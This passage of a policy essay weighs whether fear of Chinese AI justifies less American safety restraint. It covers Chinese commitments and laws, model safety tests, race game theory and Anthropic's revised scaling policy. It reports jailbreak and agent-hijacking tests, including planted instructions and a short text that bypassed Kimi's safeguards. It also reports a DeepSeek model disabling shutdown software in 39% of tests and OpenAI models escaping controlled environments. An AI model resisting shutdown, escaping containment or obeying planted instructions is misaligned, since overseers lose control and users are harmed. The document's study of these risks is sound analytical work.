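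No clause requires a company to hold back a model. Each company chooses its own baseline, and nothing follows automatically if a model crosses it. The testing clause prioritizes a model's reasoning and its performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and does not mention weapons or hacking. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was not overregulating AI. The Chinese text is more specific than the Seoul one about open models, because it calls for safety measures when a company releases one.

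The promises are voluntary, but the state is involved. The alliance works with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Singer points out that the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, CAICT also asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks when it encouraged them to share their methods. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, is the main source in English on these promises, but it also takes part in Chinese safety work, so it has some interest in showing progress.

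In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, released a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The framework adds a promise to assess how people could abuse frontier systems and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", but it still has no threshold at which a company must stop.

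Elmgren and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, but that is poor evidence of whether it has retreated from its promises. A reader's comment under their article disputes that it has, saying that the new text was a plan for future work that no company had yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises. The Chinese announcement names the institutions behind the new text but no company that signed it.

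### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the companies' own measures

The closest Chinese equivalent to an American safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025. It sets out a process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier systems. The two organisations then used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. According to Elmgren and colleagues, Chinese testers had previously done little work on chemical and biological weapons or on models that deceive people. The laboratory used software from the British AI Security Institute to run its tests.

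Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a framework for each of five American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The autumn issues of *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for offensive hacking, and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. Staging a release is restraint if the motive is safety, and so is limiting what a model will do for hackers. These steps are small next to OpenAI's pauses,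 but premise 4, read strictly, rules out steps of this kind.

### What Chinese law requires

China has passed binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, leads on most of them. Under the generative AI measures of July 2023, companies must complete a filing and registration process before offering a service to the public. Concordia AI's 2024 review, *AI Safety in China*, compares the process to licensing. The process includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

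*As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the reviews do not cover changes a company makes to a model afterwards. So a model could pass and later gain abilities that nobody reviewed. But a speaker in FAR.AI's *AI Policy in China* suggests that regulators could use the registry and the self-assessments companies must file to check for frontier risks, if they became worried about them.

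The national document that does discuss catastrophic risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is not binding. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the first version in September 2024, a second a year later and a third in September 2026. The framework has covered frontier risks, including loss of human control over AI, from the start, alongside the government's usual concerns about political content. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) considers the second version a useful guide to what technical standards, and possibly regulations, may come next.

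| Measure | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI (up to 2023) | Yes | Content, social stability, data security |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025 and 2026) | No | Political content and catastrophic risk together |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 (February 2026) | No | Harmful content, and now deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse |
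| AI ethics review measures (April 2026) | Yes | Ethics of research projects |
| Rules on human-like AI services (2026) | Yes | Protecting users, especially minors |
| AI export controls (October 2026) | Yes | Keeping technology from leaking abroad |

The ethics measures come closer than the others to regulating development. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects in advance. A committee inside a company is unlikely to stop its employer's most important project, but the review is required at a stage that the filing process does not cover.

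The export controls restrict release for a different reason. In July 2026 officials discussed with Chinese companies limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials also considered making it an offence to leak Chinese model technology. When the controls arrived in October, Concordia AI concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may sort such models into tiers by risk. If it does, Chinese law might eventually keep a dangerous model off the internet, which no American law currently does.

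Other signs are mixed. TC260 set up a working group for AI safety standards in March 2026, and its chair, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating frontier risks. The priorities the committee published two weeks later mostly concerned applications, agents and personal data. Two groups of legal scholars have included extreme risks in their proposals for a general AI law, but it is unclear whether the government will pass one. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

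So the binding rules are mainly about politics, social order and the protection of users, and the documents about catastrophe are mainly advice.

### How many developers publish safety tests

The best-known figure on practice comes from Anthropic's essay on competition with China, which reports that 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The passage does not name the 13 companies or define a safety evaluation. The figure needs some caution because Anthropic competes with those companies and was arguing for tighter chip controls. Still, a single published result would have been enough to count, and ten companies apparently had none.

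A count of developers also leaves out testing by others. Concordia AI's database held more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and at least three government-backed institutes had published tests for frontier risks. CAICT tests models regularly, but it publishes the results without company names, so a customer cannot tell which model failed. It also had not announced tests of all the frontier risks in its new benchmark for the first half of 2026.

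According to industry observers cited by Hajdari, many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and use what they have to make their models more capable. If that is right, limited computing power partly explains the missing tests. The number of chips an American company could spare for safety work might be a large part of a Chinese company's supply.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate indicators for signing a safety commitment and for disclosing how the company carries it out. The leading Chinese developers do fairly well on signing but badly on disclosure.

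### How race arguments treat this record

Some people who make the race argument leave out Chinese developers' commitments and legal obligations. David Sacks did so when he dismissed the idea that China would restrict its companies. His claim is defensible only if it is limited to restrictions aimed at catastrophic risk.

Others, including Anthropic, know the record but discount it because nobody enforces it. Anthropic grants that more Chinese researchers and policy experts worry about safety, but says this has not produced practices that match American ones. It adds that Chinese developers often release the weights of models that could help an attacker, which a company could do while keeping all six of the alliance's promises.

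The same complaint applies to American frameworks, which are also largely voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says they have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index gave failing grades to one American company, xAI, along with DeepSeek and France's Mistral. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites researcher Jonas Schuett's warning that the high cost of pausing gives developers strong reasons to comply only superficially.

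| | Leading Chinese developers | Leading American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Framework of the company's own | None for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud in late 2025 | Five of the largest have one |
| Promise to hold back a dangerous model | Only through the Seoul commitments, which three companies signed | In several frameworks, though four companies have weakened theirs |
| Legal duty before release | Registration and review, mainly of content | Publishing a framework, for large developers under California's SB 53 |
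| Clearest case of slowing down over dangerous abilities | Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, if the motive was safety | OpenAI's restrictions on Astra |

American developers do better in three of the four rows, which is enough to say that they do more about catastrophic risk, but the difference is one of degree. Someone who dismisses the Chinese promises because they are voluntary has to dismiss most of the American ones too, which leaves much less American restraint for supporters of the race argument to object to.

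A third group of critics objects that what Beijing calls safety is political. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that talks about catastrophic risk are worth having, but warns that the Communist Party's goals limit what companies and scientists can do, and that parts of Beijing's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The objection is fair for the content reviews, since making a chatbot avoid forbidden subjects doesn't stop it from helping to make a virus. It clearly doesn't apply to American frameworks. It doesn't apply to the Chinese documents on deception, loss of control and weapons either, unless one assumes that everything official is political.

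The objection also does not affect how much time Chinese developers lose. If a content review holds up a launch for three months, the company loses that time whatever the officials were looking for. Political rules therefore burden Chinese developers even though they do not protect against disaster.

Some people take the record as evidence that restraint can be mutual. Singer called the similarity between the Chinese and Seoul promises a "surprising consensus", and hoped that more Chinese companies would sign in Paris and publish frameworks. Two more had signed by the eve of the summit, but the frameworks did not follow. The overlap in wording shows that Chinese institutions read and borrow from foreign safety documents, but not that a Chinese developer would slow down because an American one had. CAICT's use of the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks as examples is better evidence for mutual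 restraint, because it means that American companies' frameworks can shape what Chinese officials ask for. Weaker American frameworks would therefore give those officials less to ask for.

### Whether China kept pace under heavier rules

Matt Sheehan replies that Chinese companies largely caught up under heavier rules. In a blunter version of this reply, American developers have nothing to fear from restraint of any kind. How far the reply extends depends on what the Chinese rules delayed.

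China's final AI rules were looser than officials first proposed. After ChatGPT appeared, regulators drafted a rule that all training data must respect the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". The rule would have set Chinese companies back by months by cutting them off from much of the wider internet as a source of training data, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. It did not take effect in that form. Regulators also eased the 2026 rules on human-like AI between the draft and the final version. China is therefore not a clear example of an industry thriving under strict regulation, because officials relaxed some of the requirements that would have hurt it most.

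The rules that survived apply mostly to public launches, so they delay releases more than development. American safety frameworks can also restrict development, as when OpenAI stopped some work on Astra before any release.

The dates are at least consistent with the reply. On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, ten months after Beijing issued the generative AI measures, and had fallen to about five months by April 2026 with the measures still in force. If the measures had greatly slowed progress, the lag should have stayed long. But most of that peak reflects GPT-4, which OpenAI released before the measures existed. Since then, Chinese companies have also learned a great deal from American models, and no one knows how they would have done without the rules.

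Chinese developers must register a model and wait for approval, which is a heavier duty than publishing a framework, as SB 53 requires. Their experience is good evidence against the fear that a law like SB 53 would give China the lead, but weak evidence about pauses in training, which Chinese law has never required.

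## How Chinese models perform in safety tests

Premise 4 concerns how Chinese developers would behave. The evidence includes their promises and how their models respond to attempted misuse. Most testers have found Chinese models easier to misuse than the leading American ones, but the gap varies widely by test and model.

The simplest safety test is to ask a model for something harmful and count how often it refuses. Jailbreak tests repeat such requests with wording that a malicious user might choose to get past the refusals. Hijacking tests measure whether an agent can be made to act against its user. As CAISI explains, the tester hides instructions in an email, a web page or other material that the agent reads while working for the user, and counts how often the agent obeys them.

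### The first jailbreak tests of DeepSeek

In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful tasks. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak, and then software and people checked whether the model had complied. The program succeeded on all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50.

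The team ran the same test on five American models. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports the range of scores, and Futurism and Capacity report the scores for Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | OpenAI and Google | Closed | Between 36% and 96% |
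| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% |

Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, did almost as badly as the Chinese model R1, with a difference of two requests out of 50. Both did far worse than the best closed models.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened R1's safety. Its test cannot show this, because it compared finished models rather than training methods. Llama 3.1 took far more computing to train and was hardly any safer in the test. R1's reinforcement learning also included some safety training, with 12,000 questions about harmlessness. Cisco sells AI security testing, and its post advised companies to use safeguards from outside suppliers, so it had a commercial interest in alarming results.

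A larger CAISI evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that a well-known jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, to go along with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American reference models did so for only 8%. If the 8% is an equally weighted average of the four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused them all. Developers can apparently train an open-weight model to resist common jailbreaks, so releasing the weights does not fully explain DeepSeek's result.

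Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates, which could be 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, a difference that would matter to a customer.

The American government had an interest in the result too. The evaluation followed a call for such tests in Trump's AI Action Plan, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". But Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), some of them at Chinese institutions, also found significant weaknesses when they tested DeepSeek's models in Chinese and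 English.

In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are particularly vulnerable because users can download and modify them, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The company advised developers who build on open models to add safety measures comparable to its own. People who download only R1's weights do not get DeepSeek's separate risk control system.

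DeepSeek also tests its models for frontier risks, a person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, 2025). Chinese companies do not announce such findings, according to the article, so outsiders cannot tell what DeepSeek found or whether it changed anything as a result.

### Tests that Chinese models pass

Chinese models do very well on some safety tests. *ELBench* (2026) tests models for use in education, and its refusal tasks include both questions sensitive in a particular region and requests that would be harmful anywhere. Chinese models gave the safe response in 94.7% to 99.7% of these tasks, compared with 39.5% to 50.4% for American models. No model refused many legitimate questions.

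The ranking changed when testers tried to manipulate the models. GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2% for resisting manipulation, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%. Chinese models could therefore look twice as safe on the refusal scores alone, or much less safe on the manipulation scores alone.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese testers often test for different dangers. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested R1 and V3 on discrimination, violation of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights and the security requirements of particular services. None of these areas specifically covers weapons or hacking, so a model could pass such a test and still help someone attack a computer network.

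*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) recorded which political questions each model refused, then measured how many of those refusals a jailbreak could undo.

| American model | Refusals undone | Chinese model | Refusals undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | DeepSeek | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | Kimi K2.6 | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | Doubao | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | 67.6% |

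The Chinese models had weaker refusals overall, at 74.5% against 40.7%. But GPT-4o did worse than three of the four Chinese models, and the gap between the two groups shrank to about 14 points in Chinese and 12 in French.

A refusal that is easy to bypass is not always dangerous, because bypassing it may only produce an answer that the Chinese government would rather hide. The DeepSeek model refused 90.3% of the questions when they concerned China and 11.1% when they concerned foreign countries.

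### Safety tests of the 2026 models

The Chinese models of 2026 are harder to jailbreak or hijack in some tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, both unaltered and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also tried 31 public hijacking attacks, none of which succeeded. When a program developed new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

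The same model helped readily when a request did not sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw, and it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American models.

Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI ran the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities, so the assessment did not compare the two countries' safeguards.

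The research organisation FAR.AI tested the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, so Moonshot had evidently trained it to refuse them. When the testers used one short piece of text, the same each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

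Tests of whether a model stays under human control are rarer. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 of them on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It reported that the model did better than DeepSeek's earlier V4 models on several, including tests involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when the model received a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when it had explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

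Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its ordinary behaviour may differ. It compared the model with DeepSeek's earlier models, which leaves open whether American models would do better. They would not necessarily do so, since OpenAI's models got out of controlled environments twice in 2026.

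### What a refusal rate leaves out

Refusal rates do not measure harm. In its biology test, CAISI checked whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were accurate, so a model that gives useless instructions can score as badly as one whose instructions work.

A model's danger depends on its ability as well as its refusals. GLM-5.2 refused far more than R1-0528, but it is much better at hacking and helped with every exploit task that CAISI set, so it may well be the more dangerous of the two.

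American scores also include safeguards outside the model. CAISI tested the safeguards of the American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers the developer had set up. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with nothing added, as someone who downloaded the weights would, and did not test Z.ai's own service, which it acknowledged might give different results. The comparison is a fair guide to what a hostile user could get from each model, but not to how carefully Z.ai trained its model, since a good classifier can make up for weak training.

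A determined attacker could still misuse an open-weight model that had a perfect safety score, because people can alter a downloaded model so that it stops refusing. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Moonshot restricts the use of its Kimi models for offensive hacking, and can enforce this on its own service but hardly at all on other people's copies.

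American open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss have this weakness too. A developer's nationality matters here mainly because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### Is a Chinese lead dangerous?

Some readers see the results as a reason to fear a Chinese lead. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one reaction to the 2025 evaluation, that Chinese models are "easier to subvert". An article in Just Security calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" and cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. It argues that the United States should act directly to degrade China's AI developers.

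The results support the claim that leading Chinese developers currently have weaker safeguards against misuse than leading American ones. "Consistently" goes too far, though, given how GLM-5.2 performed on plainly malicious requests.

The stronger reason to worry about a Chinese lead is that the world's most capable model might then be open-weight. Anyone could run it without safeguards, and defenders would have had no better model to prepare with. This would happen only if Chinese companies kept publishing their best weights after taking the lead. They might not, since Beijing has considered limiting such releases and some companies may already be keeping their best models closed.

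The tests also cannot show what a Chinese developer would do with a model like Claude Mythos Preview, because no Chinese developer is known to have built one, and they don't show whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, since weak safeguards today are consistent with either outcome.

### Are safeguards an advantage with customers?

The results can also support restraint by American developers. If Chinese models are easier to subvert, their American competitors can use safeguards as a selling point. According to Futurism, Cisco's DJ Sampath told Wired that jailbreaks become serious once companies put models into important systems, because they increase liability and business risk.

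This reasoning is strongest for hijacking, because a hijacked agent may leak its own customer's passwords, which gives the customer a direct reason to pay for protection. It is weaker for jailbreaking, because a jailbroken model mostly endangers other people and filters against misuse can annoy legitimate customers, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

Sales so far only weakly support this reading. Downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's evaluation that autumn, according to NIST. Demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling it, Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release, despite its safety gaps.

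Many of these users probably care more about price or add their own safeguards. Bad test results have evidently not driven them away. The American advantage is more plausible among companies whose agents handle money or private data, but GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks suggests that Chinese developers can reduce it.

### Does the danger arrive anyway?

A third conclusion is that American safeguards only postpone misuse. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that today's Chinese open models are probably not capable enough to do much damage, but later ones could be. The column says trying to enforce a ban would be futile and favors preparing for a world in which anyone can download powerful models without guardrails.

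UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts, which four commercially available closed models had already done. The simulation had no active defenders, and K3 was much less reliable than the best American models. But Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within two weeks of launch.

Much of this reasoning holds for misuse. If Chinese companies continue to publish weights, the safeguards on a closed American model mainly delay misuse until an open model of similar ability appears, which would take roughly four to eight months at the present lag. The claim "whatever American developers do" is too strong, though, because delays to American models would probably slow Chinese companies too.

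The time can still be useful. Defenders can use it to find and fix flaws, as Anthropic's partners were meant to do with Mythos Preview. An American company can also prevent accidents with its own unreleased models, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, even if Chinese models do poorly in safety tests.

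## Restraint alone, on condition and by agreement

The weak safeguards of Chinese models do not show whether Chinese developers would slow down if American developers did, or if the two governments reached an agreement. The China competition argument applies only to unilateral restraint, so it matters which decisions count as unilateral.

### What counts as unilateral

A developer restrains itself alone if it would hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Its restraint is conditional if its own rules make holding back depend on what rivals do, and the rivals have promised nothing. Restraint is by agreement if the developer and its rivals have promised one another to hold back, with or without a way to check that they do.

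Whether restraint counts as unilateral also depends on whether the actor is a company or a country. If Congress made every leading American developer stop for three months, no company would be acting alone, but the United States would be. OpenAI acted alone when it stopped some work on its Astra model in August 2026, but its American rivals were free to carry on, so the decision hardly held the country back.

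### Two pictures of the race

A simple game shows why the kind of restraint matters. Suppose America and China each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. The numbers are invented. Higher numbers are better for America, and China's results mirror them.

| What happens | If racing always pays | If matched restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
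| America races, China holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| America holds back, China races | 0 | 0 |

If racing is always the better choice, America gets 4 points by racing instead of 3 by holding back when China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 when China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone do not help, because each side gains by breaking them. An agreement needs a penalty for cheating that is larger than the one point a cheater would gain.

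If each side gains more from matching the other's restraint than from racing ahead, each does best by copying the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Let *q* be the probability America assigns to China holding back. Holding back is worth 4*q* to America and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so America should hold back if *q* is more than one half. Its choice therefore depends on evidence about how Chinese developers would respond, which would make no difference in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

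These pictures differ in only two numbers, which depend on how dangerous a rushed model would be. A lone win is worth less than a shared slowdown to someone who thinks racing ahead alone could end in disaster, and more to someone who thinks the danger is small.

America gets 0 in both columns if it holds back while China races, which supports the argument's conclusion. But the game allows only full restraint or none. A two-week pause would shorten America's lead by days, so the result would be close to that of racing.

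Both columns also assume that each side would rather see both hold back than both race. A rival that sees no danger would not have that preference, and would have no reason to sign an agreement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that today's race includes such rivals. He says it does not fit the prisoner's dilemma because some companies not far behind the leaders, which he does not name, would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

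### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats restraint as a matter of degree instead of a choice between racing and holding back. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

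A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore represents premise 6, the claim about how bad a Chinese lead would be, as a single number.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

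If instead every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, so that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows the capabilities | Disaster if everybody knows them |
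|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. It is also more likely when teams know each other's capabilities, a result that surprised the authors. A leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. This resembles the China competition argument, in which a short lead justifies less caution. But in this version of the model, the leader causes every disaster because the runner-up never wins.

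The model's results depend heavily on *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill and resources affect a team's speed much more than precautions do, so teams take more precautions. Evidence that most safety work has delayed American developers by days or weeks, and that they have more than ten times China's compute, suggests a high value for testing and monitoring. A long halt would delay them far longer. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas Chinese companies have stayed about half a year behind by learning from American AI models.

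### Anthropic's old promise and its replacement

Among the American frameworks, Anthropic's came closest to promising unilateral restraint. Until February 2026, the company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the exception in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grew. The original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor pushing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent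 safeguards. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the American government.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept that sentence in the July version.

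| | Before February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Anthropic pauses | No general promise to pause |
| Effect of rivals' behaviour | Careless rivals may let Anthropic lower its safeguards | Careful rivals, or a clear lead, oblige Anthropic to raise them |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended to the whole industry |
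| Protections already in place | Required | Required whatever rivals do |

So the policy changed from restraint with an exception to less restraint with conditions for adding more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out these conditions in an appendix on competitors.

Anthropic commits to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk, Anthropic commits to match or exceed their safeguards and to delay if it needs to. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar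 cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so but not necessarily a delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress in AI. Neither promise to delay applies below that level.

The appendix also contains no promise for the situation that the China competition argument describes, in which rivals are close and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, as it clarified in April. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals are already creating the same danger, however, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company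 did to encourage regulation.

### Whether the change was justified

Karnofsky defends the change mainly as a fix for a badly designed policy. The old policy seemed to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models became dangerous enough, which Anthropic's leaders thought could happen within two years. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. This created strong pressure to find that a model had not reached the threshold. Karnofsky felt that pressure, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

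Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from Opus 4 was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation the "grey zone", and expects that a company that paused in it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

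Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, and a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports.

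They nevertheless came to a more favourable view, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They think that if the company was going to use its exception, it was better to say so openly and publish more about the risks. They still think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

Events since February have given each side some support. Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier company would slow development significantly because of such a policy. In August, OpenAI stopped some work on Astra because its framework called for it. The pause lasted weeks rather than years, so it only partly contradicts him, but it shows that a framework with a promise to halt can still have an effect. The hacking of Hugging Face in July supports his point about evidence, since a real incident did more than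 any test score to persuade executives to call for a slower pace.

The case for the change is convincing for the most demanding security requirements, which no company could have met quickly alone. It is weaker for shorter delays. Anthropic could have kept a promise to stop for up to two months, for example, and a two-month stop would have used less than a third of the American lead even if Chinese developers had continued at full speed.

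### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

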